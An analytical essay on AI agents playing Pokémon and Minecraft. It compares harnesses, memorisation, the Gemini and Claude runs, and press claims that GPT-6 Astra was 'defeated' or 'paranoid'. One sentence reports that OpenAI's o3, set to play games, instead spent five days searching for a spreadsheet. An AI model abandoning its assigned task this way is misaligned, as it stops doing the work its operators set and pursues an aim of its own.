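Causes are also hard to establish from one run. If an agent changes its behaviour after an accident, the accident may be responsible, but the cause may also be nightfall, hunger or a summary the agent wrote at about the same time. To find out, an experimenter could reload a save from before the accident and let the agent continue several times with the accident and several times without it.

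### Claude and Gemini in 2025

In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player explores a fictional region and trains creatures for a long series of battles. The screen shows only a small part of the map. Unlike NetHack, the game has the same map and story every time.

Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon Red from screenshots and kept notes in memory files, including a navigation guide that Claude Opus 4 wrote for itself. One early run took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of the game. iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic's Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025) presents Opus 4's day-long run as an example of long-term planning, but the length of a run is weak evidence of planning because an agent can keep playing without making progress.

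Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, with extensive help from its harness. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the harness. It gave the model a screenshot and information from the game's memory, and replaced the agent's action history with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and criticised the agent's play. Two further copies planned routes and solved boulder puzzles, which resemble Sokoban. The prompt also told the agent to explore, so the run is poor evidence that Gemini explores without being told to.

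Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes several ways the agent got stuck. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though the report calls this anecdotal. In other cases, a false statement about the game got into the agent's goals or summaries and stayed there. For example, the agent spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard, although that item exists only in later remakes of the game.

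*Gemini 2.5* also uses the word "panic" to describe the agent's behaviour when its Pokémon were low on health. The agent's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and it sometimes stopped using its route-planning tool. Anyone with the logs could check this without deciding whether "panic" is the right word, by comparing how often the agent used the tool at low and at full health in similar places. The places need to be similar because health tends to run low deep inside caves, where routes are harder to plan anyway.

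### Later models in Pokémon

OpenAI's GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later finished one in 173 hours. We can't rank these results, because the projects used different games and harnesses and counted progress differently. *claude plays pokemon opus 4 5 follow up* argues that Claude's project is the best test of progress in the models themselves, because the other projects' harnesses give their models much more help.

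Claude finished Pokémon Red in 2026, after more than a year of attempts by successive models. *on getting unstuck* credits gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision rather than a sudden breakthrough, along with tools such as saved screenshots. The harness had otherwise become less helpful. A discussion in *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* mentions that it once included a critic like Gemini's, hints for reading the screen, and limits on memory files and button presses that helped prevent mistakes. Finishing without this help is evidence that the models themselves had improved, but a clean comparison would require running an old and a new model with the same harness.

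Claude Fable 5 then completed FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots, as Anthropic reported when it announced the model. The blogger qingze repeated the run in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* and considers the result real. But the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of the game that wasn't on the screen. For example, it wrote down the item name "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game showed it. As with the Infocom text adventures, completing the game doesn't show how much the model relied on a remembered walkthrough.

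To find out, *The Brave Wanderer* by qingze tests the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, since the model was unlikely to have read a guide for it. This is a good test, but the new game may also be harder, as one chapter alone takes a person 30 to 35 hours.

### Two runs in Minecraft

In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI streamed GPT-6 Astra playing Minecraft for 141 hours. (One report, PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026), gives 21 hours, probably by mistake.) The agent played through ordinary computer control. It built a semi-automatic farm to kill monsters called blazes and collected six of the blaze rods they drop. It also killed endermen and collected three ender pearls.

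A player needs these items to make Eyes of Ender, which are used to find and open the portal to the dragon at the end of the game. Each eye takes one pearl and half a rod, and a portal needs up to twelve eyes, so Astra had enough rods for a whole portal but only a quarter of the pearls. It put its valuables in a chest, but an exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the chest and Astra's bed. Astra discovered the loss later and spent the next several hours doing little except farming potatoes.

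*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes a run in which four agents at Google DeepMind killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents acted by writing short JavaScript programs, which typically ran for about half a minute, and read the text that came back. They wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. They died 605 times in total, so each agent died about once every 11 minutes on average.

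The team lit a portal to the Nether, the dimension where blazes live, after 1 hour and 42 minutes, and had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the underground stronghold that holds the final portal. One agent threw two eyes from different places and calculated where their paths crossed, which gave a point 43 metres from the portal room. The final portal was complete after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

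The fight took nearly 14 more hours. The dragon killed the players 69 times, and crystals on tall pillars kept healing it. After about 21 hours, one agent worked out that the players could stack dirt beside the pillars, climb it, and break the crystals by hand. The last player to strike the dragon had 2.5 of 20 health points left.

This team also nearly lost everything. A player called auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. Astra had no teammate to do this. But we can't tell from two runs whether teamwork was the main reason for the different outcomes, because the setups differed in almost every other respect:

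| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One | Four, plus an observer that did not play |
| Observations | Images on a screen | Text giving positions, health, inventories, blocks and creatures |
| Actions | Ordinary computer control | Programs, with automatic route planning |
| Memory | Notes to itself | Private notes, shared notes and chat |
| Difficulty | Not given in the press reports | Easy |
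| Items after death | Apparently kept | Dropped |
| Furthest point | Six blaze rods and three pearls | Dragon killed |

The observations may matter most. The Gemini agents used Mineflayer, a software library that reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, and that also gave them the dragon's internal state. The game was still partially observable, since the agents had to search for the stronghold, but they never had to recognise a monster from its shape. On Easy difficulty, monsters also do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player.

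### The claim to be first

Scientific American reported that Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind VPT, had named killing the dragon as a bigger target for AI than finding diamonds. Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their run was the first in which AI agents completed Minecraft autonomously from start to finish. They say the agents used only the standard Mineflayer library, with no previously scouted world or other game-specific tools written by people.

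The claim depends on that addition because, as the paper acknowledges, two community projects had already killed the dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that this took 3 hours and 56 minutes, with 388 tool calls, one death and no human input after the prompt. The Claude agent was faster on a harder setting, but it used tools that people had built for Minecraft. The Gemini agents also relied on software written by people, Mineflayer and its route planner, but they had less help because they had to write all their own programs.

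The other project paired a planner with a model that selects actions. It used a fixed world and Peaceful difficulty, where most monsters don't appear. Judging by the project's title, the planner was GPT-6 Astra and the other model was JEV. If so, the same language model ended up farming potatoes in one setup and helped kill the dragon in another, much easier one.

The Gemini run cost about $520 up to the win at introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives a final cost of $810, or $1,620 at standard prices, but in the paper those figures cover the whole session, including the observer and a day of activity after the win. All of these are estimates from list prices. Tom's Hardware puts the Claude run at about $93.

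Faldor and colleagues report that this was their first launch, so they probably didn't pick the best of many runs. They acknowledge that one run can't show how reliably the setup succeeds.

### "Defeated" and "paranoid"

Vals AI wrote that Astra "appeared defeated" after losing its items, and that it became paranoid about creepers. Several news sites repeated these words along with a few lines from the agent's log. The people who chose those lines already had a story in mind. They also published very little of the log, since at one note a minute Astra would have written 8,460 notes in 141 hours.

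The evidence for "paranoid" is a note, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, that a tall green thing ahead was sugar cane and not a creeper. The note corrects a false alarm, whereas a paranoid agent would presumably keep treating the plant as a threat. Telling a green plant from a green monster is an ordinary difficulty for an agent that works from images, and Mineflayer would have avoided it by naming the plant.

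Extra caution may also have been sensible. If checking a suspicious shape takes ten seconds and overlooking a creeper would wipe out ten hours of progress, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a creeper is above 1 in 3,600.

Other notes are even weaker evidence of a mood. Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) treats the words "screw up and drop things" as self-criticism. Crónica's *La IA se "deprimió" y se volvió paranoica jugando Minecraft* (2026) gives a Spanish translation of the same line that means you *can* ruin it and drop things, which sounds more like a warning about a risky operation.

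Astra also wrote itself a note to carry critical items "with keepInventory" and never again leave them in an unguarded chest. KeepInventory is a setting that lets players keep their items when they die. If it was on, as the note implies, the items were safer in Astra's inventory than in any chest, so the note was good advice.

None of the published lines has the agent giving up its goal, so "defeated" rests on the potatoes alone. There are at least three simpler explanations:

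- **Food.** Astra had lost its equipment and its bed, and a player who starts again needs food. One note tells the agent not to waste another night chasing dark pink pixels, which were pigs. Hunting had evidently gone badly, and potatoes don't run away.
- **Notes.** According to Beebom, Astra repeated its lesson about the chest over and over. An agent that keeps rereading warnings may choose safe activities for that reason.
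- **Repetition.** A long history of farming may lead to more farming, as with the repeated actions in Gemini's Pokémon run.

An experimenter with a saved copy of the run could test these explanations. If Astra stops farming when given plenty of food, hunger is the likely reason it farmed. Deleting the warnings from its notes would test whether they kept it farming, and deleting the record of recent farming would test whether it was repeating what it had just done. If Astra still ignored the dragon after getting its rods and pearls back, "defeated" would start to look like a useful description. It would also help to know how much time Astra spent on potatoes before the explosion.

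PCGURU cautions that Astra was not depressed. It suggests that the behaviour shows how a goal-following system responds to an unexpected loss, a poor assessment of its situation and patterns from earlier mistakes. This explanation is more careful than calling Astra depressed, but nobody has tested either one.

Notes can keep an agent on an unhelpful course. AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to play games but instead spent five days searching for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. o3 had earlier described itself as the custodian of a similar document, which may have encouraged the search.

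The Gemini agents' notes also affected their later behaviour, with better results. After early deaths in the fight with the dragon, they wrote rules such as never waiting on the arrival platform. The team won, which may be why nobody described this caution as paranoid.

Faldor and colleagues also use human terms, listing "looking out for each other" among the team's emergent behaviours, along with specialisation, shared memory and correcting mistakes. Nobody assigned roles or told the agents to rescue each other's items. But the general instructions asked them to build reusable tools, record lessons in shared memory and report honestly, so those habits are less surprising than the word "emergent" suggests.

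The recorded programs are better evidence than the descriptions. Nineteen minutes into the run, a player called gyldenia warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix then appears in 655 programs, including some by each of the four agents.
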